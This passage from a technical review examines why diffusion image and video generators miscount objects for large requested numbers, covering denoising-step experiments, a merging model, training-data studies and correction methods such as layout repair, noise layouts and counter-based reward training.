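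The evidence for the other models is more limited. In FLUX.2 [klein], redrawing the random detail changes the number of objects, as counted by people, about half as much as changing the requested number does for requests of 4 to 12, and about four fifths as much for requests of 20 to 30. Qwen-Image shows a similar trend when SAM 3 does the counting. So in these models too, the number word's advantage over random detail shrinks as the requested number grows, but this happens at larger numbers.

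### When the number word acts

A number word could fail to set the number of objects because it never gets from the text encoder to the denoiser, because it acts too late, or because the denoiser cannot turn it into a quantity. To find out when it acts, Yue and Vance changed the number in the prompt for only a few denoising steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, the prompt specified four cribs during one window of five steps and two cribs during the other 35.

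With "two" and "four", the switch had a clear effect only in the first ten steps. Switching in the first five changed the count for 58 per cent of the object types, and 76 per cent of those changes went towards the new number. With "twelve" and "twenty-five", switching also had the most effect in the first five steps, where it changed the count for 64 per cent of the types. But only 46 per cent of those changes went towards the new number, and writing the old number in digits changed the count for almost as many types. No automatic counter detected a later window in which the large number took effect. People's counts showed one small shift midway through the process, but it came from four pictures that people had counted inconsistently.

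Large numbers also act early in the other two models, but there they tend to move the count towards the new number. In FLUX.2 [klein], 82 per cent of the changes in the first six of 50 steps went towards the new number, and the first twelve steps produced the whole effect. In SDXL, the first ten of 40 steps produced roughly the whole effect.

The same early steps settle the composition. In a typical run of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the coarse layout is nearly final by step 2, but the count takes longer. By step 9, SAM 3's count for the half-finished picture was close to its count for the finished one in 47 per cent of runs that requested four objects and 28 per cent of runs that requested twenty-five. SAM 3 may miss objects that are already present in a blurred picture, so the true figures are probably higher, but many large groups seem to reach their final size after the number word has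 stopped affecting the image.

The text encoder preserves information about the size of large numbers. Using only the CLIP encoder's output, a simple regression put large numbers it had not seen in training in the right order in 89 per cent of comparisons, against 98 per cent for small ones. The denoiser, however, responds to a change from one large number to another mostly as a change of wording and only slightly as a change of quantity. Changing "two" to "four" altered its predicted velocity 2.8 times as much as changing "two" to "2", but changing "twelve" to "twenty-five" altered it only 1.3 times as much as changing "twelve" to "12".

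Using the denoiser as a classifier gives similar evidence. The method adds noise to a picture with a known number of objects and checks which number in the prompt lets the denoiser predict that noise best. With pictures of two and four objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium chose the correct number in 83 to 93 per cent of cases at noise levels just below pure noise. With pictures of twenty-five, it chose "twenty-five" over "twelve" in only 32 to 54 per cent of cases at first, rising to 71 per cent when the noise had fallen a little further, to t = 0.91. Zhao and colleagues used the same method on the unmodified FLUX.1-dev and found that its answers clustered around 14 for smaller crowds and 30 for larger ones.

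Attempts to strengthen the effect of the number word failed. Amplifying the difference between the predictions for "twelve" and "twenty-five" by up to ten times in the first ten steps left the order at 0.41. Adding the change in velocity that turns "two" into "four" to a request for twelve reduced the median count from eight to four. That change seems to push the image toward four objects rather than toward a larger number.

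Yue and Vance also trained the model further on its own correctly counted pictures, including 1,653 crowds of 12 to 30. It learned to draw up to about twelve objects. Beyond that, when people counted the objects, larger requests produced larger crowds no more reliably than in a control version trained on the same crowds with the number words shuffled. The control drew a median of 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25. So the model can draw large crowds, but it does not link a particular large number to a crowd of that size.

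### Supplying the number as a picture

An image might set the count even if a word in the prompt cannot. Yue and Vance cut out one object from an image the model had made, pasted as many copies into a grid as the prompt requested, and mixed the grid with noise. The mixture was about 9% image and 91% noise (t = 0.909 in flow-matching notation). The model then ran the last 31 of its 40 steps as usual, with the ordinary prompt.

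In a test on 16 types of object, people counted exactly the right number in 59 per cent of the resulting pictures, against 4 per cent of those made from the prompt alone. Prompts that described the grid in words, such as "twelve cribs arranged in three rows of four", gave the right number in 7 per cent of pictures, by SAM 3's counts on 58 types. This rose to 24 per cent when generation started from a grid of plain ellipses, 35 per cent from a grid of some other object, and 52 per cent from a grid of the object itself.

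The models also often keep the planted number when the prompt asks for a different one. Yue and Vance planted a grid of one size in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev and asked for another. The models drew the number in the prompt in 0.7 to 3.5 per cent of pictures and kept the planted number in 50 to 64 per cent, after allowing for chance. Changing the object in the prompt had much more effect than changing the number. When the prompt named a different object of similar shape, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium repainted most of the grid as that object in 75 per cent of pictures.

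This is not quite a fair comparison of the grid and the number word, because t = 0.909 comes at the end of the steps in which number words affect the count. A fairer test started from pictures of 16 to 20 objects with almost full noise, at t = 0.991, and asked for twelve or twenty-five. Asking for twelve lowered the count in 98 per cent of the pictures, but asking for twenty-five raised it in only 18 per cent. The resulting pictures averaged 8.3 and 10.6 objects, respectively. When the starting pictures had three objects, asking for two or four moved the count in the right direction almost every time.

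Zhao and colleagues had already raised accuracy by writing a layout into the noise. Yue and Vance use their grid only as a probe, because it makes the pictures look worse. The grid shows that the denoiser can produce a crowd of a given size when the noise already contains one.

### Objects that merge

Wadhwa and colleagues explain some missing objects by merging. Suppose a picture has M regions, each with room for one object at the size the generator draws it. Each of n objects lands in a region at random, independently of the others. Two objects in the same region look like one, so a viewer sees R objects, where R is the number of occupied regions.

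A given region stays empty only if all n objects miss it, which has probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ. The expected number of visible objects is therefore

E[R] = M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

When n is small compared with M, the expected loss, n − E[R], is close to n(n − 1)/(2M). The reason is that n objects form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares a region with probability 1/M. The chance that no two objects merge is the product

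(1 − 1/M) · (1 − 2/M) · … · (1 − (n − 1)/M)

With M = 100, for example, twelve objects form 66 pairs, so the expected loss is about 0.66 of an object (0.64 by the exact formula), and the chance that none merge is almost exactly one half. Thirty objects form 435 pairs, so the expected loss is about 4.35 objects (3.97 by the exact formula), and the chance that none merge is below 1 per cent. Requesting two and a half times as many objects therefore makes the expected loss about six times as large. This would explain why exact-match accuracy can fall sharply while pictures still look roughly right.

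A generator that spaces its objects out should lose fewer. Wadhwa and colleagues let each object go to an unused region with probability λ and to a random region otherwise. With q = 1 − λ, the formula becomes

E[R] = (M/q) · (1 − (1 − q/M)ⁿ)

For thirty objects and M = 100, setting λ = ½ reduces the expected loss from 4.0 objects to 2.1, and λ = 1 eliminates it. Such spacing could explain why NumBench's grid prompts score higher. But the formula depends on the number of regions M and the share of random placements q only through the ratio M/q, so doubling M has the same effect on the average count as halving q.

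The merging model can only lose objects, and Wadhwa and colleagues note that it cannot explain overcounting, the substitution of one kind of object for another, or a preference for scenes of a familiar size. Yue and Vance's pictures contain clear cases of overcounting and of a preferred size. On the objects chosen for easy detection, SDXL drew a median of 26.5 for prompts for sixteen and 43.5 for prompts for thirty. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's crowds of four to nine look like a preferred size. Merging also cannot explain why FLUX.1-dev's crowds shrink as the requested number grows, because E[R] always rises with n.

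A test of available space also gives evidence against merging as the main cause in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Adding "seen from far away" to the prompt roughly halved the area of each object, which should allow more regions and fewer collisions. The median count still rose only to nine or ten and stayed flat for requests from twelve to thirty, and the order barely changed (0.54 against 0.46). The word "tiny" raised the order to 0.65, but one of the three detectors did not confirm the increase.

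Merging fits FLUX.2 [klein] better for requests of 12, 16, 20 and 25 objects. The formula with M = 100 predicts averages of 11.4, 14.9, 18.2 and 22.2 visible objects, and people's median counts were 12, 15, 19 and 20. For a request of 30, however, it predicts 26, and the median was 9. The formula also predicts far too little variation. If 20 objects fell at random into 100 regions, the number visible would typically vary by about one from picture to picture. FLUX.2 [klein]'s counts vary by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, even after Yue and Vance remove people's counting errors, so merging can account for at most a small part of its mistakes.

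## What training data teach about numbers, colours and positions

If merged objects account for only a small part of the missing ones, the larger question is why these generators don't learn from training how many objects to draw for "twenty". A common explanation is that people rarely count the objects in a photograph before posting it, so web captions contain few examples of large numbers matched to pictures.

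Captions that give an accurate count are much rarer for large numbers than for small ones. For *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), a group at Google searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for captions containing a spelled-out number from two to ten. They kept an image only if an object detector found that many objects in it. About 158,000 images passed for "two" and about 100 for "ten". Above six objects, captions usually contained "many" or "a group of" instead of a number. The detector probably rejected some correctly captioned images of large groups, but that can hardly explain a ratio of more than 1,000 to 1.

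Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 tended to draw a number of objects more accurately when that number was more common in captions. They used a language model to find phrases such as "three small boxes" in a sample of captions from LAION-2B, then tested Stable Diffusion 3 with 830 prompts for each number. Larger numbers are both rarer in captions and harder to draw, so the correlation does not show whether frequency itself affects accuracy. To separate the effects of frequency and difficulty, they built training sets in which they controlled both.

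### Scenes with known contents

The MOSAIC tool renders simple three-dimensional scenes from above, with no object hiding another, so every label is exact. Images for the colour task contain a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours. In the position task, a second sphere lies in one of ten directions from a brown one. Images for the counting task contain one to ten identical spheres scattered at random.

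For each task they trained new models from scratch on 2,000, 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 images. In the uniform sets, every class was equally common. In the skewed sets, the frequencies fell off in a pattern inspired by LAION-2B. The skewed set of 100,000 counting images, for example, had 22,550 images of one sphere and 3,000 of ten.

The models were a U-Net and a diffusion transformer with about 90 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each. The denoiser received a label such as "count 10" instead of a sentence, so a weak text encoder could not cause the errors. Networks trained to recognise the number, direction or colours in a scene, called classifiers, checked 50 generated pictures per class. The counting classifier was right on 99.97 per cent of real scenes passed through the image compressor.

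Jeong and colleagues reported each model's results from the point in training where it scored best. This makes the counting results look better, because counting accuracy often fell later in training.

### Between memorising and learning to count

Both designs scored above 90 per cent on colours and positions at every training-set size, whether or not the data were skewed. Counting accuracy, however, was nearly perfect with 2,000 images, dropped sharply with 10,000 and 50,000, and recovered with 100,000, where the 90-million-parameter model reached 96.2 per cent on uniform data.

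The success with 2,000 training images came from copying. Jeong and colleagues compared each generated picture, pixel by pixel, with its two nearest training images, and classed it as memorised if the nearest was less than a third as far away as the second. Nearly all the pictures generated by models trained on the smallest sets met that test. Copying a training image of seven spheres produces a picture with seven spheres even if the model has learned nothing about the number seven.

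A training set of 10,000 images was too large for the U-Net to copy and too small for it to learn from. The model drew a single sphere correctly every time, but drew ten spheres correctly in only 44 per cent of attempts, although it had trained on 1,000 pictures of ten.

Arithmetic suggests why ten spheres are so much harder. If a scene has 100 possible places for a sphere, one sphere can be arranged in 100 ways, two in 4,950 and ten in about 17 trillion. A thousand training pictures can cover every arrangement of one sphere and a fifth of the arrangements of two, but almost none of the arrangements of ten, so the model has to learn a rule that holds for arrangements it has never seen.

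Jeong and colleagues tested whether crowding alone explained the fall in counting accuracy by adding objects, up to ten per scene, to the colour and position tasks. With 10,000 images, accuracy on those tasks also fell, though less than on counting. So crowded scenes are hard to learn in general, and counting adds a further difficulty. Wadhwa and colleagues similarly found that the requested number affected the scores of finished generators more than layout or appearance did.

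Restricting where the spheres could go recovered much of the lost accuracy. In the grid version of the task, the scene is divided into ten sectors around a centre, and each sphere sits in its own sector, slightly displaced at random. Counting improved at every size of training set. Accuracy also rose in a harder version with cars, textured backgrounds, text prompts and models of about 200 million parameters, from 70.0 to 99.2 per cent with 10,000 images and from 87.2 to 99.8 per cent with 100,000.

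The grid makes the task easier, however, because each number has only one arrangement. One object always goes in the first sector, two always go in the first and second, and so on. A model can therefore score well by learning ten arrangements, even if it cannot draw seven objects in any other positions.

Other work also suggests that models need more data to learn properties of the whole image, such as number, than to learn local ones. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* reports that models trained on medium-sized data sets produce output that is coherent up to a certain scale but not as a whole. A sphere's outline depends on a small patch, while the number of spheres depends on the entire image. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) studies models that receive a location for every object, and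 links their ability to combine instructions to predictions that depend on only a few pixels and a few instructions at a time. A denoiser can follow a list of locations region by region, but the label "ten" doesn't specify what belongs in any particular region, which may be why a fixed grid helps so much.

### The loss falls while the counts get worse

Training loss fell smoothly in every run, but with too little data, counting accuracy did not keep improving. With 10,000 images, the U-Net counted best after 2,000 training steps. By step 20,000 it was regularly drawing too few spheres, although the pictures were still sharp and varied.

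The loss on images kept out of training rose for all but the largest data set, so the models were overfitting, that is, fitting the training images better and new ones worse. Pictures with fewer than five spheres moved close to particular training images first, while those with larger groups stayed far from any of them. Models of 40 and 200 million parameters showed the same dip, and an extra training signal to keep the number labels distinct did not prevent it.

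A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that a generator is learning to count. This also held for a much larger model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned on about 1,500 realistic images with captions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One run used captions about positions, such as a cup on top of a chair, and another used captions about numbers. The loss fell in both runs, but accuracy rose for positions and declined for counts. The pattern was the same when they changed the learning rate and the size of the added weights.

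The test is small and does not reproduce the whole MOSAIC result. The small models trained from scratch on 2,000 images memorised them and counted almost perfectly, whereas Stable Diffusion 3 got worse after training on even fewer images. The test also used GenEval's object detector to check the counts, and the detector can miss objects in crowded pictures. The test does show that training on images with the correct number of objects can make a released generator's counts worse.

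### Rare numbers or too few examples

In the MOSAIC experiments, skewed frequencies mattered much less than the size of the training set and the number of objects in the scene, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that they have only a limited effect. This result weakens the caption explanation, but less than it first appears to.

The skew in these sets is mild. Pictures of two spheres outnumber pictures of ten by about 6 to 1, compared with roughly 1,500 to 1 in the filtered LAION-400M images. Even so, models trained on the medium-sized sets counted somewhat worse with skewed frequencies than with uniform ones.

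A number can be rare in its share of the training set or in its absolute number of examples. MOSAIC is evidence against a small share being the main cause of counting errors and, if anything, supports too few examples as the cause. The largest skewed set had 3,000 pictures of ten spheres, all alike and perfectly labelled, and the models learned from it. Filtering LAION-400M left about 100 usable images for "ten", showing all sorts of objects. If larger groups also need more examples, web captions provide the fewest examples of the numbers that need the most.

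Studies of other concepts also link frequency in the training data with accuracy, though loosely. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compares images of the 25 most common and the 25 rarest concepts in one test set, made with three text-to-image models. The images of common concepts matched real photographs of them far more often. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) reports exceptions for relations between objects. The model drew some relations correctly that had appeared at most ten times in its training data, and it failed on some frequent ones, apparently drawing a more common relation instead of the one in the prompt.

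Captions also rarely describe positions. Jeong and colleagues found that "in front of" appears more than ten times as often as "left of" or "right of" in LAION-2B. *Getting it Right* (2024) reports about 6 spatial phrases per 100 captions in LAION and 21 per 100 in COCO, a smaller collection with captions written for the purpose. In *Improving Explicit Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation through an Automatically Derived Dataset*, Salaberria, Azkune and colleagues (2024) generated 9.9 million captions with explicit spatial relations for existing images and fine-tuned two Stable Diffusion models on them. Scores on VISOR, a benchmark for spatial relations, rose by up to 9 points. This is good evidence that the shortage of spatial captions causes part of the trouble with positions, though the modest gain suggests that it does not cause all of it.

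For numbers, *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* names a cause besides rarity: nouns are usually enough to match a caption to its image, so CLIP gains little in training by using the number. The researchers built a training set with balanced numbers and penalised CLIP for scoring a caption with the wrong number above the correct one. An image generator trained with the new CLIP and the new data drew the requested number of objects more reliably. Because the researchers changed CLIP and the data together, the result does not show which change helped more.

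### Combinations the training set never shows

A generator also has to draw combinations that no training image contains. Jeong and colleagues tested this by arranging pairs of properties, such as colours and numbers, in a ten-by-ten table and leaving whole diagonals out of training. Each diagonal contains every colour and every number once, so with eight of the ten diagonals left out, the training images still include every colour and every number, but only 20 of the 100 pairs. The training sets stayed about the same size because the remaining pairs appeared in more images.

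Accuracy on the missing pairs fell as Jeong and colleagues removed more diagonals. It fell least for pairs of a sphere colour and a cube colour, more for a colour and a number, and most for a colour and a direction. Larger training sets helped but did not stop the decline. With half the pairs missing, the colour errors were mostly near misses, such as purple turning into red or blue, and the counts were usually off by one. The direction errors had no clear pattern.

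The same thing happened with more realistic objects. When the training set never showed a certain pair together, such as two laptops, the model often drew only one object. Using a text encoder raised accuracy somewhat, but the decline remained. It also remained when the labels for different properties were kept clearly separate. In these experiments, most of the difficulty came from the denoiser.

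The ranking of the three tasks may partly reflect what the experiment left out of the training data. In *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models of 350 million parameters to draw one icon above another. The models drew unseen pairs perfectly if every icon had appeared equally often in the top and bottom positions, even when the training set covered few of the possible pairs. If some icons had never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy never reached 100 per cent, and with small sets of icons it levelled off below 50 per cent.

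In MOSAIC's colour task, every colour still appears on both spheres and cubes no matter how many diagonals are missing. In the position task, the missing pairs are pairings of a colour with a position, the kind of gap that did the most damage in the icon experiment. Chang and colleagues also found that unequal frequencies hurt when there were few icons to learn from.

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports that models recombine properties better when the training labels describe all of them. A web caption that mentions a car but not its colour is an incomplete label.

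Changing how pictures are sampled may not make up for missing combinations. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, studied generators that build a new combination by adding up predictions learned for its parts, say a white couch and a black chair. They split the error in two:

d(P̃, P*) ≤ d(P̃, P_θ) + d(P_θ, P*)

d is a distance between distributions of pictures. P* is the correct distribution for the combination, P_θ is the one implied by the denoiser's learned predictions, and P̃ is the one the sampler draws from. A better sampler shrinks only the first term on the right. When the new combination looks unlike anything in the training data for either part, the second term often dominates, because the denoiser has had little training on such pictures. In those cases a recent correction to the sampler made the errors worse. Soiffer and colleagues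 conjecture that in some such settings no change at generation time can fix the problem efficiently. Their analysis covers explicit sums of predictions, so it applies only indirectly to a generator given one ordinary prompt.

### From rendered spheres to large generators

FLUX.1-dev has 12 billion parameters, more than 130 times as many as the MOSAIC models, and was trained on far more varied pictures. MOSAIC cannot show how many captioned images such a model would need to learn "ten", or what happens above ten. But because Jeong and colleagues kept everything else the same, they could show that these designs can learn to draw up to ten objects, and that balanced, perfectly labelled data are not enough when there are too few images.

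As a partial check on large models, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev and two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5 on up to 500,000 images of cut-out objects pasted onto grey backgrounds, with every number of objects from 1 to 50 equally common. The table gives FLUX.1-dev's average counting error, in number of objects, for a kind of object missing from the training images.

| Training images | Requests 1–10 | 10–20 | 20–30 | Above 30 |
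|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 4.00 | 8.82 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 3.11 | 7.80 |
| 5,000 | 0.23 | 1.98 | 3.41 | 7.57 |
| 500,000 | 0.27 | 1.38 | 3.25 | 8.48 |

The first thousand images brought most of the improvement, and the next 499,000 added almost nothing. Exact-match accuracy stayed below 23 per cent for all three models. That figure understates accuracy on small numbers, since a model that got every request up to ten right and every larger one wrong would score 20 per cent.

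Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limit lies in the diffusion design itself. Their training was short, though, at no more than 10,000 steps of 64 images, or 640,000 images in all, compared with about 41 million images over 20,000 steps for each MOSAIC model. However, they report that longer training improved near misses and hardly changed exact counts.

How often a number appears in the training data still affects large models. When Yue and Vance trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on images of counted crowds, the model stopped following the requested number at about twelve, the most common number in the training set.

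## Methods for getting the count right

Besides training generators on counted pictures, researchers have tried to correct the count by changing the wording of the prompt, the layout, the starting noise or the denoising itself. Many of these corrections help with requests for up to ten objects. Above ten, the most accurate ones give the denoiser a location for each object.

### Rewording the prompt

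Guo and colleagues tested four ways of rewording prompts on the fifteen systems in T2ICountBench, with requests for 1 to 15 objects in a plain home scene. One turned "12 watermelons" into "3 times 4 watermelons". The others split the number into a sum, asked for a grid, or gave the objects positions. All four lowered the average share of prompts passed, from 42 per cent to 34 with the grid, 26 with multiplication, 23 with addition and 20 with positions. Only three of the sixty combinations of system and rewording improved, by one or two points each.

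Clumsy wording probably explains some of the drop in accuracy. A prime number has no useful factors, so "13 chairs" became "1 times 13 chairs". When prompts used multiplication, the accuracy of Adobe's Firefly 3 fell from 42 per cent to 10. A third of the requests were for one to five objects, so it must have failed most of even those. The test is good evidence against putting arithmetic in a prompt, but weak evidence about fluent rewrites by a language model, which gave Qwen-Image a few extra points on requests for two to four objects.

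Rewording does little for large numbers either. Zhao and colleagues listed every object separately in the prompt ("object 1", "object 2" and so on), which raised the share of exact counts from 20 to 26 per cent on requests for 1 to 50 objects. Besides describing a grid in words, Yue and Vance tried writing the number in digits, changing the guidance strength and picking the best of four pictures on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For requests above ten, none gave the right number in more than about 6 per cent of cases.

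### Repairing the layout

CountGen corrects the generator's planned layout partway through making a picture. In *Make It Count*, Binyamin, Tewel and colleagues (2024) run SDXL about halfway and look for separate objects in its attention. If the prompt asks for several cats, cross-attention shows which patches belong to cats. Self-attention, in which patches exchange information, helps tell the cats apart, because in one layer the patches of different cats have clearly different features. A clustering algorithm then groups the patches into one region per cat.

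If there are too many regions, CountGen deletes the smallest. If there are too few, a small network adds them one at a time in plausible places, such as a sixth kitten in a row of five. Binyamin and colleagues trained this network on about 10,000 pairs of SDXL layouts that differ by one object. They made each pair by keeping the starting noise and changing the prompt, for example from "two cats" to "three cats", which usually leaves the rest of the layout in place. When SDXL then generates the picture, an extra loss strengthens the attention to "cat" inside the regions and weakens it outside them. CountGen also stops background patches from taking information from the cat patches, so stray cats are less likely to form in the background.

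On CoCoCount, a set of 200 prompts for 2 to 10 objects of one kind, people found the right number in 54 per cent of CountGen's pictures and 26 per cent of plain SDXL's. CountGen's network for adding objects goes up to only ten, which may partly explain why its NumBench score, the best on prompts with one category, still fell so steeply as the requested number grew.

Bounded Attention, the other research method in NumBench, requires the user to draw a box for every object and then confines each object's attention to its box. When Binyamin and colleagues gave it the right number of boxes in random places, people found the right count in 30 per cent of the pictures, barely more than for plain SDXL. Random boxes can overlap or make no sense for the scene, so both their number and their placement matter.

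A language model can plan the boxes instead. Binyamin and colleagues tested an early version of this method, in which GPT-3.5 placed the boxes for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and its counting accuracy was poor. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what a current language model could do.

Newer image models accept boxes directly. Yue and Vance gave two of them, GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble, a regular grid of 12 to 30 boxes. People counted exactly the right number of objects in 46 per cent of GLIGEN's pictures and 68 per cent of InstanceAssemble's, compared with 4 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was given only the prompt. The GLIGEN figure is slightly too high, because people sometimes counted a filled box as the named object even though it did not look like one.

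### Writing the layout into the starting noise

Zhao and colleagues put the boxes into the starting noise. They choose one box for each requested object and change the noise inside it in one of three ways. They multiply it by 0.1, which leaves a nearly blank patch, or replace it with the same fixed patch of noise in every box, or add a smooth bump at the centre of each box:

z(x) = ε(x) + Σⱼ w · exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖² / (2σⱼ²))

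Here ε(x) is the ordinary noise at position x, μⱼ is the centre of box j, σⱼ is proportional to the size of the box, and w = 0.3 sets the height of the bump. The generator has to learn what these bumps mean, so Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 pictures whose objects had been counted, with the noise altered to match.

For requests of 1 to 50 objects, the same training with ordinary noise gave the right number 20.0 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 39.2 per cent with bumps, 81.0 per cent with fixed patches and 85.3 per cent with near-blank patches. For requests above thirty objects, near-blank patches gave the right number 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for ordinary noise, and almost every miss in the whole test was within two objects of the request.

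These pictures are line drawings of rabbits on a grey background, and the rabbits are about as easy to draw and count as any objects could be. CountGD, the automatic counter that scored the pictures, is right on 99.8 per cent of such images. In natural scenes with two to six objects, the best version raised accuracy from 74.8 to 86.3 per cent. This is still a useful gain, and most of it came in scenes with four or more objects.

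In this method, whoever places the 38 boxes has already done the counting, so the number in the prompt matters little. The 85 per cent mainly measures how reliably FLUX.1-dev puts one rabbit in each box.

### Correcting the picture while it forms

Other methods keep the ordinary noise and intervene during denoising. At any step, the computer can turn the denoiser's prediction into a rough preview of the finished picture, and a counting network can count the objects in it. *Counting Guidance for High Fidelity Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023) uses the relative error as a loss:

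L = ((count in preview − N) / N)²

where N is the requested count. The gradient of L shows how to change the predicted noise so that the counter's answer moves closer to N, and the method applies a small change of this kind at each step. In one example, "ten apples on the table" went from three apples to ten. On CoCoCount, though, people found the right number in only 22 per cent of its pictures, according to Mondal and colleagues. The method runs on an older Stable Diffusion model, which accounts for some of that.

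*CountDiffusion* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a preview of the image to decide where to make corrections. After about 15 of 40 steps, the preview is blurry but already shows how many objects there are and where. Grounded SAM, which finds and outlines named objects, counts them. The method then restarts from the same noise and repeats the early steps. If there is an extra dog, for example, it weakens the attention to "dog" in that spot, and if a dog is missing, it strengthens that attention in an empty area. Outside the corrected area, it reuses the saved results of the first run so that the background stays the same. If the prompt names several kinds of object, the method corrects each kind in a separate run and averages the results.

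With SDXL, CountDiffusion raised accuracy on CoCoCount from 34 to 59 per cent. On prompts with two or three kinds of object and one to three of each, accuracy rose from 5 to 31 per cent. These scores are hard to trust fully because Grounded SAM counts the objects both within the method and in the evaluation. If it misses a dog half hidden behind another, CountDiffusion adds an unneeded dog, and the picture scores as correct when Grounded SAM misses the hidden one again. Li and colleagues report that the method still struggles with large numbers of objects, because both the generator and the counter do.

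*ATHENA* (2026) also counts the objects in a preview, but uses words to correct the number. If the preview shows five cups and the prompt asks for seven, it steers the denoiser away from a version of the prompt that says "five". According to Yue and Vance, this kind of steering improves counts up to ten, though their own similar attempt with larger numbers failed. *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) takes longer because it repeatedly generates a picture, counts the objects and adjusts the vectors that the text encoder passes to the denoiser.

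Two methods work on the denoiser's internal signals without counting a preview. *CountCluster* (2025) groups the object's attention map into clusters and adjusts the latent image during the first ten steps so that the clusters match the requested count. For *CountSteer* (2025), Boo, Kim and colleagues generated 400 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and sorted them by hand into two equal groups, one with the right count and one with the wrong count. For each early step and network block, they averaged each group's query vectors and took the difference between the two averages. During generation, they add this difference to the model's own query vectors, scaled according to how far those vectors are from the average for the correct pictures.

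Accuracy on requests for one to four objects rose from 50 to 54 per cent. Each version was tested on 100 pictures, so the difference is four pictures and could easily be due to chance. Boo and colleagues left out larger numbers because Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost always fails above four.

### Training with a counter

Training can make the generator itself better at counting. The simplest method is to fine-tune it on pictures with verified counts, which helped Zhao and colleagues' models mainly with small numbers. Training the text encoder to count also helps. The image generator in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* drew the right number 1.5 to 2 times as often with the counting-trained CLIP as with the original. The largest gains so far come from reward training, in which a counter scores the generator's own pictures and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

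ABACUS, by Mondal and colleagues, starts from UniLIP-3B, an open model that both reads and generates images. They first trained the reading half to count, on 2 million densely labelled images, and then froze it. The generating half makes eight pictures for each prompt, and the reading half counts the objects in each. The reward for a count of ĉ when the prompt asks for c is

R = exp(−|ĉ − c| / c)

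plus a small bonus for how attractive the picture is, to discourage ugly pictures with the right count. Training then raises the probability of pictures that score above the average of their group of eight and lowers the probability of the rest. Because the error is relative, five objects instead of four earn 0.78 and 31 instead of 30 earn 0.97. The incentive to get the last object right therefore shrinks as the number grows.

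On CoCoCount, people found the right number of objects in 77 per cent of ABACUS's pictures and 39 per cent of UniLIP-3B's. Scored by the object detector YOLOv9, the figures were 71 and 34 per cent. YOLOv9 was not used in training, so these scores avoid the circularity in CountDiffusion's. By the same measure, fine-tuning on counted pictures alone reached 45 per cent. Adding rewards from an outside counter raised this to 62 per cent, and using the model's own counter instead raised it to 71. Mondal and colleagues attribute the last gain to the two halves of the model adapting to each other. But the reading half is frozen at this stage, so a simpler explanation is that the model's own counter is more accurate than the outside one.

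Training took about 44 hours in total on eight high-end GPUs, and pictures generated afterward need no correction. Generating eight pictures and keeping the best raised accuracy to 80 per cent. As requests grew larger, accuracy fell only from 72 to 68 per cent, but the aesthetic score fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

The benefits of rewarding correct counts for small numbers do not seem to carry over to larger ones. Zhao and colleagues had people check pictures from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained with Flow-GRPO, an earlier reward method. The model drew the right number of objects 95 per cent of the time when asked for four, 44 per cent for five and 2.5 per cent for seven. Yue and Vance found that the same kind of training made the model follow requests for two to eight objects more consistently. When they compared pairs of requests for 12 to 30 objects, the larger request produced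 more objects in 38 per cent of pairs, down from 49 per cent before the training.

### Video

In video, the count also has to stay the same from frame to frame. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Speak*, adapt layout repair to Wan, a family of open video generators. Their method, NUMINA, runs the first 20 of 50 generation steps and then examines the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention map. Most of these maps are blurred, so NUMINA selects the heads with the most useful ones. It picks the self-attention head that separates objects best, judging by contrast, structure and sharp edges. For each noun, it also picks the cross-attention head with the strongest peak. It combines the selected maps into a map of countable regions for every frame.

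If a region is surplus, NUMINA erases the smallest. If one is missing, it copies the smallest and puts the copy where this cost is lowest:

cost = overlap with existing objects + squared distance from the centre of the layout + λ · squared distance from its place in the previous frame

The last term keeps the new object from jumping about. The generator then starts again, strengthening or suppressing attention in the changed regions, most strongly in the early steps.

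To test NUMINA, Sun and colleagues wrote CountBench, a set of 210 prompts with one to three kinds of object and counts from 1 to 8. Grounding DINO counts the objects in each frame. Counting accuracy is the share of correct counts, averaged over kinds of object and frames. Temporal consistency is the share of pairs of neighbouring frames in which the count stays the same, so a clip that shows three cats throughout scores 100 per cent even if the prompt asked for four.

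On the smallest Wan model, accuracy rose from 42.3 to 49.7 per cent overall, and from 11.3 to 20.7 per cent for eight objects. On the largest, with 14 billion parameters, it rose from 53.6 to 59.1 per cent. Having a language model add detail to the prompts instead raised it to 56.9 per cent, more than half the gain, with almost no extra computation.

Consistency on the smallest model rose from 81.2 to 83.4 per cent. In a clip of 81 frames, a consistency of 81 per cent means the count changes about fifteen times. Objects rarely appear and vanish that often in a few seconds, so some of the changes probably come from the detector losing an object and finding it again.

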